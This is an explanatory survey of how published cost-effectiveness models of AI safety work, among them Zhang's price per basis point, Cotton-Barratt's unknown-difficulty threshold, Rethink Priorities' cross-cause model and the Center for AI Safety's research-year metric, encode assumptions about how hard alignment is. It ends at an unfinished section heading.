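# How published AI safety cost-effectiveness models represent alignment difficulty

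## What does alignment difficulty mean in a cost-effectiveness estimate?

A cost-effectiveness estimate of AI safety work is an attempt to calculate how much good a given amount of money or labour does when it goes towards preventing disasters from advanced AI. This work includes alignment, which is technical research on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, and policy work on how companies and governments build and use such systems. Health economists make the same kind of estimate for vaccines and malaria nets, but they can compare deaths in villages with and without nets. Nobody can observe how many catastrophes a research grant prevented, so anyone who makes an estimate for AI safety has to assume something about how hard the problem is.

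In a cost-effectiveness estimate, alignment difficulty is the amount of safety effort needed before people can build advanced AI without catastrophe. Effort may be measured in dollars, researcher-years or hours, and it includes everything the field has put in up to a given point.

Most of these estimates come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Linchuan Zhang (2021), in *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe?*, asked how much the movement should pay to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. The answer would help research organisations choose topics. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk from asteroids this century at about one in a million, so removing all of it would be worth only a hundredth of that price. Charity evaluators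 also want such a price, and *What does good look like for longtermism?* proposes a threshold for deciding which charities to recommend to donors who care about the far future.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, launched a fund in 2026 that splits donations among other funds according to how much good the next dollar does at each and how fast that amount falls as the fund receives more money. Individuals also use cost-effectiveness estimates to choose careers, and these estimates can be unreliable. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026) values an early-career researcher's work in equivalent donations, but its author later found a figure of unknown origin in it and warned that other numbers were probably wrong. Economists ask how much whole countries should spend, as Jones (2025) does for national income in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential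 Risk?*

### Basic terms

*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Zhang's test is whether the event permanently cuts the value of the future to less than half of what it could have been. A permanent dictatorship that left billions of people alive might meet one definition but not the other, so two people using different definitions could credit the same grant with different amounts of risk reduction even if they agreed on how hard alignment is.

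A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, and here it measures absolute changes in the probability of existential catastrophe. Estimators often state relative reductions instead, and confusing the two produces very large errors. Ord estimates total existential risk at about one in six. A 1% relative cut in that total removes about 17 basis points, while a 1% relative cut in the asteroid risk removes one ten-thousandth of a basis point.

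The average value of safety work is the total good it does divided by the total effort. Its marginal value is what the next dollar or researcher adds, which is what a donor or job-seeker needs to know. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* uses an average to estimate the value of one career. It gives the alignment community a 10% chance of averting disaster in the scenarios where its work plausibly matters, then divides by the expected number of people in the field. A commenter objected that 500 people would have much more than half the chance that 1,000 people have. Suppose 1,000 people have a 10% chance and 500 have an 8% chance. The average contribution is then one in 10,000 per person, but each member of the second 500 adds only one in 25,000. The objection depends on diminishing returns. If a problem can be solved only once the field reaches some critical size, the next person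 can add more than the average.

A back-of-envelope estimate multiplies a few single best guesses. Suppose that a grant of $100 million lowers the chance of human extinction by one basis point. With eight billion people alive, that is 800,000 lives in expectation, or $125 per life, before counting anyone not yet born. (Zhang was comfortable funding work at about that price in 2021, and called the underlying thoughts "very fragile".)

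A Monte Carlo model replaces each best guess with a range of values and their probabilities. It draws one value from each range, calculates a result, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of results. Rethink Priorities used 150,000 draws in its 2023 model comparing AI safety with global health and animal welfare. That model also draws whether a project succeeds, so many runs record no benefit. The method shows how uncertain a conclusion is given the ranges, but somebody still has to choose the ranges. Rethink Priorities' researchers warn that a distribution can give a false sense of having captured ignorance when it has replaced that ignorance with something fairly arbitrary.

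### From dollars to value

The estimates differ a good deal in their units and in their ambitions, but they share one chain of steps. Dollars buy effort, effort changes the probability of catastrophe, and the estimator multiplies that change by the value at stake:

Value of a grant = [S(E + m/c) − S(E)] × V

Here m is the size of the grant in dollars and c is the cost of one unit of effort, such as a researcher-year, so m/c is the effort the grant buys. E is the effort the field will put in without the grant. S is the success function, which turns effort into a probability of avoiding catastrophe. V is the value of avoiding catastrophe.

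The term in square brackets compares the future with the grant to the future without it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote a series of essays on prioritisation at Oxford in 2014, makes this comparison central to valuing research. If another donor would have hired the same researcher, E already includes that person's work and the grant adds nothing, however good the research.

When a grant is small compared with the field, the formula reduces to a slope:

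Value per dollar ≈ S′(E) × V / c

S′(E) is the gain in the probability of success from one more unit of effort. If a unit of effort costs c dollars, raising that probability by one basis point costs 0.0001 × c / S′(E) dollars. For a career, c drops out because the person supplies the effort directly. Economists looking for the best level of spending, m, increase it until the last dollar buys one dollar's worth of safety.

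Effective altruists often group the same quantities as importance, tractability and neglectedness. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* defines importance as the good done per percent of the problem solved, tractability as the percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources, and neglectedness as the percent increase in resources per extra dollar. Multiplying the three cancels the percentages and gives the good done per extra dollar.

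V varies greatly between estimates. Some authors count only people now alive, while Rethink Priorities' model covers a thousand years by default and lets users extend that. E is uncertain too. 80,000 Hours cites a 2025 count of 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI, but its own estimate is a few thousand. Dividing a fixed gain by the larger headcount gives a result perhaps two or three times lower. Today's headcount may also be the wrong one to use. In Daniel Dewey and Cotton-Barratt's calculator *How much does work in AI safety help the world?* (2015), users enter the size of the research community by the time developers build potentially risky systems.

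Alignment difficulty enters the estimate through S. A harder problem does not necessarily mean less value per dollar. If alignment is easy, the field will probably succeed with the effort it already expects to make, so S is close to 1 and nearly flat. If alignment is extremely hard, S is close to 0 and also nearly flat, because a little more work still leaves the field far short. Extra effort raises S the most when the field is likely to end up near the required amount. A person's overall probability of catastrophe is little help in estimating the value of a donation, because it reflects the height of the curve at E, while the value depends on the slope there.

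### Four places where difficulty enters

Many estimates contain no success function. The estimator asserts a value for the square bracket, and that number includes an unstated assumption about how difficult alignment is. In its median case, *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* assigns the whole field a 50% chance of cutting extinction risk by 5% through five years of research, then calculates the impact per researcher. On a graph of success against effort, this is a single dot joined to the starting point by a straight line. A reader who thinks alignment is ten times harder can only lower the 5%, because the estimate has no figure for required effort. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 model, the user similarly enters a proportional cut in yearly risk.

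The commenter on the careers post suggested a more explicit model, in which each doubling of cumulative effort removes a fixed share of the risk, over some range. That share represents difficulty, and a smaller share means a harder problem. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years reduces risk by as much as going from 2,000 to 4,000, so each researcher-year in the second range reduces risk by half as much on average.

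Difficulty can also mean the total effort a problem requires, which is unknown. Cotton-Barratt defines it this way in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). In his model, a problem is solved completely once the resources devoted to it reach a threshold D, and not at all before. He contrasts giving every child a laptop, where planners can estimate the cost fairly well, with building a fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values, where even the order of magnitude is unclear. His rough test for that much uncertainty is that no tenfold range of D should hold more than 30% of one's probability. Averaging over the possible values of D gives a success function, in which the probability of success rises gradually with resources. He acknowledges that a fixed threshold is a simplification, since resources are not all alike and researchers may get lucky, but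 he doubts that this would change the results much. Dickens (2016), in *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection*, applies the idea to AI with a range for the hours of work needed.

These treatments can give the same result. If someone spreads their belief about D evenly over a range of orders of magnitude, the unknown-threshold treatment implies the same gain from every doubling within that range.

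All of the treatments so far keep the curve fixed as effort accumulates. In the remaining one, S depends on effort and also on the date or on how capable AI systems have become. Work may be worth more at some times than at others, or there may be a rising requirement, meaning that the effort required grows as the systems become more powerful. A rising requirement would look like an S-curve, flat at low and high effort and steep in the middle, that shifts to the right each year. If a field doubles its effort while the requirement also doubles, it is no closer to success. Jones includes time in a limited way, through the number of years before the risk arrives, which affects how much spending can achieve.

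### The main models

| Model | Year | Unit of effort | Success function | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt | 2014 | Any resource | Fixed but unknown threshold, with a log-uniform prior (equal probability for every order of magnitude in a range) | Chance of success from one more unit: 1/(z × ln(y/z)), where z is effort so far and y the largest plausible requirement |
| *How much does work in AI safety help the world?* | 2015 | Members of the research community | Set by the user's inputs | Set by the user's inputs |
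| Dickens | 2016 | Hours of research | Unknown total of required hours, log-normal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) | Value per donation, with an 80% interval nearly four orders of magnitude wide |
| Zhang | 2021 | Dollars | None; risk reduction per dollar taken as given | About $100 million per basis point as a price worth paying |
| Rethink Priorities, cross-cause model | 2023 | Dollars | Proportional cut in yearly risk, with chances of no effect and of backfiring | No single figure; results in equivalent years of healthy life per $1,000 |
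| Jones | 2025 | Share of GDP | Removable part of the risk shrinks exponentially with spending | At least 1% of GDP a year in most scenarios |
| *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* | 2026 | Researchers | Fixed share of risk removed per doubling of staff | A few million dollars a year in equivalent donations per researcher |
| Rethink Priorities, Cross-Cause Fund | 2026 | Dollars | Diminishing-returns curve for each fund | Recommended split of an assumed $200 million budget |

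## How do philanthropic back-of-envelope estimates turn money into risk reduction?

Zhang's figure in the table above is a price per basis point of risk reduction, not derived from a success function. A grant-maker can use such a price to value a proposal with one division, without estimating how much work alignment needs. At $100 million per basis point, a typical $5 million grant removes a twentieth of a basis point.

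The price of risk reduction reflects a view about alignment difficulty, but it combines the cost of a researcher-year with the slope of the success function, which is how much each additional researcher-year raises the chance of success. A low price might mean that researchers are cheap or that work on the problem makes rapid progress. Two funders could agree on $100 million for opposite reasons without realizing it.

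People also use "dollars per basis point" to mean either what a basis point is worth or what it costs. One commenter on Zhang's question multiplied seven billion people by 0.01% and by $5,000, roughly what the best global health charities spend to save a life, and got $3.5 billion. Another assumed a steady population of ten billion and valued each person's year at $10,000, which gave $333 billion with a 3% annual discount rate and $100 trillion with a rate of 0.01%. These figures estimate V, the value at stake, and do not depend on how hard alignment is.

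NunoSempere (2026) suspects in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* that this confusion has inflated the valuations of long-term projects. He gives the example of headphones he once valued at $6,000 to $100,000 for their effect on his mood and productivity. Excellent headphones cost less than $500, so that is what he should pay. Similarly, a donor with a fixed budget should look for the cheapest basis points available, regardless of how much a basis point is worth.

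### Open Philanthropy's last dollar

Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker that has funded global health, farm animal welfare and work on catastrophic risks. It became Coefficient Giving in 2025 and directed over $1 billion that year, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It has long reasoned in terms of its "last dollar". Under this reasoning, a funder with a fixed pot should make a grant if it does more good per dollar than the worst grant the funder will eventually make, and otherwise keep the money for later. That worst grant's cost-effectiveness is the bar.

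The first benchmark for giving that helps people today was cash transfers to people in extreme poverty. These were reasonably cost-effective, and a funder could probably give away almost any amount this way, according to Coefficient Giving's *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*. Long-term work has no such obvious fallback. Open Philanthropy had also decided to divide its capital into buckets, each with its own standard, and expected to recommend at least half of the total for long-term causes. It therefore needed to know whether it could spend that much on long-term causes and still do good.

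On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated a cost of roughly $200 trillion per world saved, in expectation (Eevee, 2021, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*). The figure comes from dividing a cost in the billions by the small fraction of a world that the money is expected to save. One world saved is 10,000 basis points of risk reduction, so the estimate works out to $20 billion per basis point.

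This estimate is for research and development to speed up the response to new pathogens, not for AI safety. Open Philanthropy chose that intervention because it seemed robust and could absorb a lot of money. Cotra described the estimate as conservative and thought that work on AI risk was currently more cost-effective. This implies only that she expected a basis point of risk reduction from AI work to cost less than $20 billion, and she didn't say how much less. The cost of pandemic research is not evidence of how hard alignment is.

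Zhang was puzzled that this price was 200 times his own $100 million. Much of the gap comes from the purpose of Cotra's estimate, which was to set a lower bound on the value of long-term spending and compare it with the near-term alternative. Even that comparison is close if only people alive today count. At $20 billion per basis point, saving one of eight billion people costs about $25,000, which Zhang reckoned was about five times worse than handing out malaria nets. The $20 billion price also could not describe what donors expected from their current grants, because effective altruists had perhaps $50 billion in total at the time, which would buy only two and a half basis points.

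### Zhang's price and the answers to it

Zhang posted his question in November 2021 and gave his views on funding at several prices. The $100 million applied to work with reliable estimates of its effect. At $300 million, he leaned towards funding time-sensitive work. At $1 billion, he leaned weakly against funding, though he thought research and seed funding would be worthwhile. At well over $10 billion, he was against funding, and weakly against even much research into the idea.

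He worked backwards to get the first number. He knew of one intervention, which he declined to name, that people had gone from rejecting to accepting over a few years without any important new evidence, and he inferred a price from that. He then adjusted for his own possible bias and for how much money donors might have in future. A friend divided the available funds by the remaining risk, discounted for the difference between marginal and average work, and got a slightly smaller number.

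Other people's answers ran from $25 million to $1 billion:

- One respondent started at $50 million for well-directed money, then asked what sum they would be willing to see taken away from existing organisations in exchange for one basis point. The answer fell to $25 million.
- Another gave a "very rough gut estimate" of $1 billion, on the grounds that donors had plenty of money and few projects that could grow without getting worse.
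- A third assumed that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants for reducing catastrophic risks, were 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as the best global health grants. Saving a child's life cost about $4,250, so a basis point came out at $34 million to $340 million. The respondent warned that this was the wrong way to do it, since the conclusion was an input.

None of these answers is based on an estimate of how much work alignment requires. The agreement around $100 million is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most respondents drew on what the same small group of funders had already paid for and felt good about. In September 2022 Zhang added that his figures were off-the-cuff, that he saw more reasons to raise the price than to lower it, and that he worried others would build on them. By then, people at Rethink Priorities were using thresholds of this kind.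 A researcher there estimated that a project to scale up food production after a nuclear war would cost $260 million per basis point, with a 70% interval from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion, and noted that this would meet the organisation's median threshold of $500 million.

### What a government would pay

Governments can justify paying much more for risk reduction because they put a high value on their citizens' lives. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley apply standard US cost-benefit analysis to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They argue that the package is worth buying even if future generations are given no weight. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, so their basis points of risk are not quite the same as Zhang's.

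Shulman and Thornley project that their proposed package of catastrophe-prevention measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the risk of global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points (10 basis points). If a catastrophe kills at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, that reduction lowers each American's chance of dying by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, it saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the cost. With a value of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 points, which they consider a better estimate, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

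The 0.1-point risk reduction is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a very large set of worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and acknowledge that a full defence would need more detail than their chapter has room for. The 0.1-point figure implies a price of $40 billion per basis point of risk reduction, and their preferred estimate implies $8 billion.

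Pandemic measures account for about $300 billion of the itemised costs, while AI safety and governance "might cost up to $10 billion". The chapter does not separate out the risk reduction from AI work, so it gives no cost per basis point for AI alone. Its figures do imply how effective the AI spending would need to be. On the most conservative assumptions, the US government should pay up to about $65 billion per basis point of risk reduction, so $10 billion for AI is worth funding if it removes about 0.15 of a basis point. The chapter uses Ord's 10% estimate of AI risk over a century, which is about 105 basis points per decade if the risk is constant. The AI spending therefore needs to remove about 0.15% of the decade's AI risk. Assuming constant returns, it would meet that threshold even if removing all of the decade's AI risk cost nearly $7 trillion.

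For the question of difficulty, I think the most useful thing about the government case is that its bar is low enough for very pessimistic readers to accept. It is less useful to a reader who thinks $10 billion of safety work would achieve nothing because the problem needs far more. Although the text dates from 2025, the largest share of the costs comes from President Biden's 2023 budget request, and the AI figure is a round number.

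### The hidden assumption

The price per basis point of risk reduction, multiplied by the total risk, gives the cost of removing all of the risk. Suppose the total risk from AI is 10%, or 1,000 basis points, and every basis point costs the same to remove. Removing all of the risk then costs $100 billion at $100 million per basis point, and $1 trillion at $1 billion per basis point. The two prices therefore imply estimates of alignment difficulty that differ by a factor of ten.

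People who agree on the price of risk reduction can still disagree about the total cost, which also depends on how large they think the risk is. A price of $100 million per basis point (0.01 percentage points) implies that eliminating the risk would cost $10 billion if the risk is 1% and $500 billion if it is 50%.

None of the estimators above believes in constant returns, and a marginal estimate does not require them to. A donor deciding about $5 million only needs to know what the next $5 million does, not how returns change after that. Someone who thinks the first half of the risk is cheap to remove and the rest nearly impossible can still estimate that removing one basis point of risk costs $100 million today.

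One respondent to Zhang went further and sketched part of the curve. They assumed that effective altruists had $50 billion and guessed what existential risk would be if various amounts of it disappeared. With all the money in place the risk was 10%, and with none of it 17%. Splitting the guesses into slices gives the price that each part of the money pays:

| Part of the $50 billion | Risk before and after | Implied price per basis point |
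|---|---|---|
| First $30 billion | 17% to 12% | $60 million |
| Next $10 billion | 12% to 10.8% | $83 million |
| Next $5 billion | 10.8% to 10.35% | $111 million |
| Next $3 billion | 10.35% to 10.13% | $136 million |
| Last $2 billion | 10.13% to 10% | $154 million |

The respondent reported only the last row, $154 million, as the answer. The other rows show that the price more than doubles as the money runs out, and that a 10% risk remains at the end. The respondent said these numbers are guesses, but they amount to a success function.

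The marginal defence fails when spending is large. In a separate forum discussion, one commenter expected the next $10 billion to lower existential risk by about one percentage point, or $100 million per basis point. For the $190 billion after that, the commenter thought the reduction might be a lot less than 0.1 points per $10 billion, which would cost more than $1 billion per basis point. A donor with $5 million can ignore the second estimate, but it matters to a government planning to spend $100 billion or a philanthropist who wants to know whether a fortune would be enough.

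Prices also go out of date. Zhang's figure describes the opportunities of 2021, and the field has since grown. If returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of effort removes the same amount of risk, the next basis point costs ten times as much in a field ten times larger. If returns follow a different curve, the price might barely change or might fall. The price alone gives no way to update it, so updating it takes a new guess.

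Some prices are averages, so the extrapolation is built in. NunoSempere divides all the money available for reducing existential risk by all of the risk and gets about $5.4 million per basis point. He uses this figure as an ambitious bar that only excellent grants should clear, which is reasonable. It is a poor guide to what the next dollar buys, because it assumes that the existing money could bring the risk to zero. He also sets a ceiling of about $3 billion per basis point by imagining 10 to 100 million people working for 5 to 50 years to take a risk from 100% to zero. If a project costs more than that, he argues, even all of humanity's effort could not scale it up enough to solve the problem.

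He also estimates the cost of reducing risk through technical AI safety research, by estimating what the whole safety community has achieved and giving each new entrant a proportional share. The estimates range from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of risk reduction, with a median of $27 million. The mean is about $94 billion, because in some draws the research achieves almost nothing and the cost per basis point is enormous. Averaging basis points per million dollars instead gives 0.136, or about $7 million per basis point. A donor who wants to maximise expected risk reduction should use this second average. The two averages differ by a factor of more than 10,000, entirely because of how the model handles the possibility that safety work barely helps.

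### Stopping at research produced

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and supports other researchers, published models of its programmes for attracting people into the field. It measured the programmes' output in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) to avoid strong assumptions about how research lowers risk, and to work with quantities that are easier to check, such as how many people attend an event and what they work on afterwards.

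One QARY is a year of work by an average research scientist on adversarial robustness, which is the study of how to make AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them. For each participant in a programme, the model calculates:

QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt

Scientist-equivalence converts other roles into scientists, with a professor counting as 10 and a PhD student as 0.1. Ability compares the person with the average researcher. Relevance is the value of an hour on the person's topic relative to an hour on adversarial robustness. The integral runs over a 60-year career. A programme's benefit is the number of QARYs with it minus the number without it, and its cost-effectiveness is that benefit divided by its cost in millions of dollars.

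The simplest worked example is a $100,000 programme for 100 researchers. Without it, their work has no relevance to safety. With it, they spend 60 years on work of relevance 0.01, so each produces 0.6 QARYs, and the programme produces 60, or 600 per million dollars. (This leaves out all the discounts.)

In the full models, paying an outstanding scientist for a year to study trojans (hidden behaviours planted in an AI system) costs $500,000 and yields 84 QARYs, or 170 per million dollars. A prize competition on the same subject yields 390 per million. An evening social at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, cost $5,200 and yields an estimated 150 QARYs, or 29,000 per million. The social does so well because it cost only about $15 a head and because the model assumes that it shifts many careers very slightly towards safety. That shift is a guess, and a small error in it would change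 the result a great deal.

Alignment difficulty still enters these models indirectly, through the relevance weights and the time discount. The relevance weights are judgements about which research will help make AI safe. Trojan research gets a weight of 10. A hypothetical prize for work on power aversion, which means training AI systems not to seek power, gets 100, and mainly for this reason it yields 490 QARYs against 26 for the trojan prize. The time discount reflects a judgement about when research is most valuable. By default, research done next year is worth 20% less than research done today, partly because early work draws other people into a new subject. Someone who thinks useful safety research must wait for more advanced AI systems would reverse the sign of the discount. Under the default, a research year today is worth six research years eight years from now. If the value of research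 rises by 20% a year instead, it is worth only 0.23 of one.

The Center suggests that others could convert QARYs into basis points of risk reduction with a fixed exchange rate, but choosing that rate requires the missing assumption. If $100 million spent on outstanding scientists buys one basis point, then a basis point takes 200 scientist-years, or about 17,000 QARYs. Removing a 10% risk at constant returns would take 17 million QARYs. Applying the same rate to conference socials gives a basis point for less than $600,000, which is hard to believe, and the Center notes that socials scale much less well than workshops or prizes. The exchange rate would also have to depend on how much research the field had already done, and the Center acknowledges that its models ignore threshold effects.

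## How does Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model represent a project's chance of success?

The Center for AI Safety counted research but did not estimate how much that research lowers risk. Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model, an online tool launched in November 2023, estimates how many years of healthy life a project's funding produces. To value an AI safety project, a user has to state how likely the project is to work.

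### From a budget to a change in risk

A user describes a project with these inputs:

- the budget, as a range of dollar amounts
- the chance that the project has any effect on the risk
- the chance that an effect, if there is one, is good
- the size of a good effect, as a proportional cut in the yearly risk, and the size of a harmful effect relative to it
- the number of years before the effect fades
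- the yearly risk of extinction in each of several future eras, and the number of people who could be alive in them

On each draw, the model randomly determines whether the project has any effect and whether that effect is good. A draw counts in the project's favour only if the project averts a disaster that would otherwise have happened. If no disaster was coming, the draw records zero even if the project lowered the risk. Rethink Priorities chose random outcomes over the simpler method of scaling every result down by the chance of failure so that donors could see how often their money would achieve nothing.

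*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's report from the same research project, shows how the size of an effect combines with its duration. A project changes the yearly risk r to (1 − f) × r for as long as its effect lasts, where f is the fraction of the risk removed. For example, a yearly risk of 0.2229% adds up to 20% over a century. Halving that yearly risk for five years lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 55 basis points, while halving it for fifty years lowers the chance by about 510 basis points. The fraction can also be negative, for example when a project adds to political instability and so makes nuclear war more likely.

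Since f is a fraction of the remaining risk, successive projects have diminishing returns. Two projects that each remove 10% of the remaining risk together remove 19% of the original risk. Muñoz Morán kept this assumption partly because he found the diminishing returns realistic. The assumption doesn't determine how much more risk a larger budget removes, because a user can enter any f with any budget.

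### The defaults for an AI megaproject

The tool's ready-made projects included a small AI misalignment project and an AI misalignment megaproject. One user recorded the megaproject's settings as a budget of $8 billion to $28 billion, a 97.3% chance of no effect, a 70% chance that an effect, if there is one, is good, and a harmful effect 30% as large as a good one. These settings imply a 2.7% chance of any effect and about a 1.9% chance of a good one. Another user read the chance of success as 3%, which is close to the chance of any effect.

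The expected change in risk follows from these numbers:

Expected share of risk removed = p × [g − (1 − g) × h] × f

Here p is the chance of any effect, g is the chance that the effect is good, h is the size of the harm relative to the benefit, and f is the fraction of risk that a good effect removes. With the default values, the expression equals 0.027 × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3) × f, or 0.0165 × f. The possibility of harm lowers the project's expected benefit by about 13%.

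The value of f is harder to determine. One user quoted a range of 0.001 to 0.05 from the tool without naming the project, and another quoted 0.000001 to 0.000055 for the small AI project. For the megaproject, a user calculated an overall cut in existential risk of about 0.6% over the next century. If that is a proportion of the risk, a successful megaproject removes between 22% and 36% of it, depending on how the user counted harm. The figure could mean 0.6 percentage points only if the risk is above a third, because even a megaproject that removed all of the risk whenever it worked would remove only 1.6% of it on average.

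The table below uses 10% for f, a round figure between these readings. It also uses a 10% risk from AI over the years when the effect lasts, and a budget of $18 billion, the middle of the default range. Only the chance of an effect varies.

| Chance of any effect | Expected share of risk removed | Basis points removed | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% (default) | 0.16% | 1.6 | $10.9 billion |
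| 5.4% | 0.33% | 3.3 | $5.5 billion |
| 27% | 1.6% | 16 | $1.1 billion |

The tool's output allows a rough check. For the megaproject, a user recorded an average of 154 years of healthy life per $1,000, or 2.8 billion years for $18 billion. If ten billion people would each lose a thousand years of healthy life to extinction, that equals a 2.8 basis point reduction in extinction risk, at about $6.5 billion per basis point. The true price is probably higher, because some of the 154 years may come from preventing smaller disasters. Even $6.5 billion is far above the $100 million per basis point that Zhang was comfortable paying.

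The same user found that more than 99.6% of draws showed no effect, compared with 97.3% in the settings. Most of the difference comes from draws in which the project changed the risk but not whether a disaster happened.

### Where difficulty goes

The model uses the budget only as a divisor. If a user doubles the budget and changes nothing else, the value per dollar halves, because the chance of an effect stays at 2.7%. The user supplies the term S(E + m/c) − S(E) directly, as a product of chances and sizes, and the model has no input for how much work the field has done or how much the problem requires.

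The default projects show how little the model ties a project's chance of success to its budget. A commenter noticed that the megaproject was more likely to fail than the small project, and had expected the opposite. The Rethink Priorities team agreed with the reasoning and said it would probably update some of the templates.

Someone who disagrees with the defaults about alignment difficulty has to change the 2.7%, and it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. When a commenter objected that $8 billion ought to buy more than a 3% chance, a team member replied that money adds little if the problem is very hard or very easy. Even if the difficulty is in between, someone still has to persuade companies and governments to adopt the solution, and the team member thought the politics of this looked "extremely daunting".

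People with different views can enter the same single number. Someone who gives 5.4% to alignment being in the middle range and a 50% chance to adoption arrives at 2.7%. So does someone who gives 27% to the middle range and 10% to adoption, though the two disagree fivefold about the technical problem and would probably want to fund different work.

A project's expected effect is its chance of having an effect multiplied by the size of that effect, so a 2.7% chance of removing 10% of the risk is equivalent on average to removing 0.27% for certain. One commenter argued that a certain, small effect was more natural, since a project of any size must change the risk at least slightly. Rethink Priorities replied that such tiny effects would be hard to specify without being arbitrary, and that recording many draws as exactly zero makes the program faster.

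### Projects that backfire

Most of the estimates in the previous section leave out the possibility that safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. Rethink Priorities included it because any project able to reduce certain risks seemed able to raise them too. By default, its model gave AI projects a substantial chance of doing so.

By default, harm is 30% as large as the benefit, and the expected effect is positive if at least 23% of effects are good. If harm is as large as the benefit, the threshold rises to 50%. The size of the harm therefore matters about as much as its probability, but grant-makers have little evidence about either.

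In the exchange about the megaproject, the team member thought it plausible that the defaults should have a higher chance of an impact and a lower chance that the impact is good, because a few billion dollars would probably "shake things up". If the chance of any effect were 20% and only 40% of effects were good, the expected cut in risk would be 2.7 times the default, but the chance of doing harm would rise from 0.8% to 12%. A donor who cares only about the expected cut in risk should prefer this version, while a cautious donor might refuse to fund it.

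### What drives the results

The settings for AI have much less influence on the long-run results than the settings for the far future. Within the default thousand years, Earth's capacity limits the population. If a user extends the period, people in the model spread from Earth in every direction at a constant speed. Rethink Priorities found that in that case, the time until humanity's descendants go extinct and the speed at which they expand mattered more than any other inputs.

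The result is more sensitive to the speed of expansion and the time until extinction than to the chance that a safety project has an effect. If people spread at speed v and settle space at a constant density, the population after t years is proportional to (v × t)³, and the total years lived until extinction at time T are proportional to v³ × T⁴. Doubling the speed therefore multiplies the value of survival by eight, and doubling the time until extinction multiplies it by sixteen, while doubling the chance that a project has an effect only doubles the result. A tenfold error in that chance changes the result as much as an error of a factor of 2.2 in the speed or 1.8 in the time.

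Users disagreed about the future by far more than this. One commenter thought the defaults undervalued work on the long-term future by a factor of more than 10²⁰ relative to the near-term benefits the model counts for other causes. The team replied that the defaults were only a starting point and that users could set higher speeds and populations.

If the background risk is the same every year, its level does not affect the value of cutting one year's risk by a given fraction. Muñoz Morán adds up the value of each future year, weighted by the chance that humanity survives to see it. If the risk is r every year for ever and each year is worth v, cutting one year's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving that year by f × r. Surviving the year is worth v / r, which is the value of that year plus everything expected after it. The r cancels, so the cut is worth f × v. A person who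 thinks alignment is hard, and therefore expects a high risk every year, gets no extra value from safety work in this case. They get extra value only if the risk later falls, so that surviving the dangerous years leads to a long future.

In the model, a project lowers a yearly risk for a few decades and then stops working. That seems a reasonable description of a temporary regulation, but one commenter pointed out that solving alignment might have permanent effects. The team suggested that users could approximate a permanent effect by setting a very low risk after the next century and treating the project as a small boost to the eventual solution. The team also said that the model leaves out outcomes that people survive but that are as bad as extinction, such as a permanent loss of human control.

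The defaults also gave a project to prevent natural disasters about the same cost-effectiveness as the AI projects, which surprised a commenter who thought natural disasters posed a tiny extinction risk. Much of that project's value came from preventing disasters too small to threaten extinction. The team told users to put "very little trust" in the defaults because its members had failed to agree on them.

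### Why the average can change sign

When the model is set to include a long future, the average result of 150,000 draws varies between positive and negative from one run to the next. Rethink Priorities reports that the average stabilizes only after billions of draws.

This happens because the average depends on very few draws. In the example above, with the default chances, a 10% cut and a 10% risk, the project has an effect in about 4,050 of the 150,000 draws. It prevents an extinction in about 28 of those and causes one in about four. The other draws contribute nothing from extinction. The value of survival varies so widely that the largest of these 32 results can outweigh all the others combined. If the project caused the extinction in that draw, the average is negative, which would happen in roughly one run in nine. The problem is worse for the small AI project, which would be expected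 to prevent an extinction in fewer than one of the 150,000 draws even if it were certain to have an effect.

This instability comes from the method of calculation and is no reason to doubt that the project helps on average. A commenter suggested calculating the change in risk exactly and using random draws only for the value of the future. Dickens, who had treated the required hours of research as unknown in his 2016 model, also helped design this tool and later wrote code for more exact methods in his spare time.

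Rethink Priorities describes two other problems that more draws would not help with. The model draws each input independently, though some of them are probably correlated. If projects are more likely to backfire in the worlds where humanity would expand fastest, their expected value could be hugely negative.

Alignment difficulty is a likely source of such a link, since a harder problem could both raise the risk from AI and make each project less likely to help. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In the easy one, the risk is 2% and the project has a 4.9% chance of having an effect. In the hard one, the risk is 18% and the project's chance is 0.5%. The averages are 10% and 2.7%, as in the example above. Multiplying these averages overstates the project's expected benefit almost threefold, because the project is more likely to work where there is less risk to remove.

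The model may also have the wrong inputs. Rethink Priorities warns that the model's ranges will be too narrow if it leaves out something important, because they cover uncertainty about the inputs' values but not about which inputs to include. Required effort is one input that could be added.

### Duffy's twelve projects

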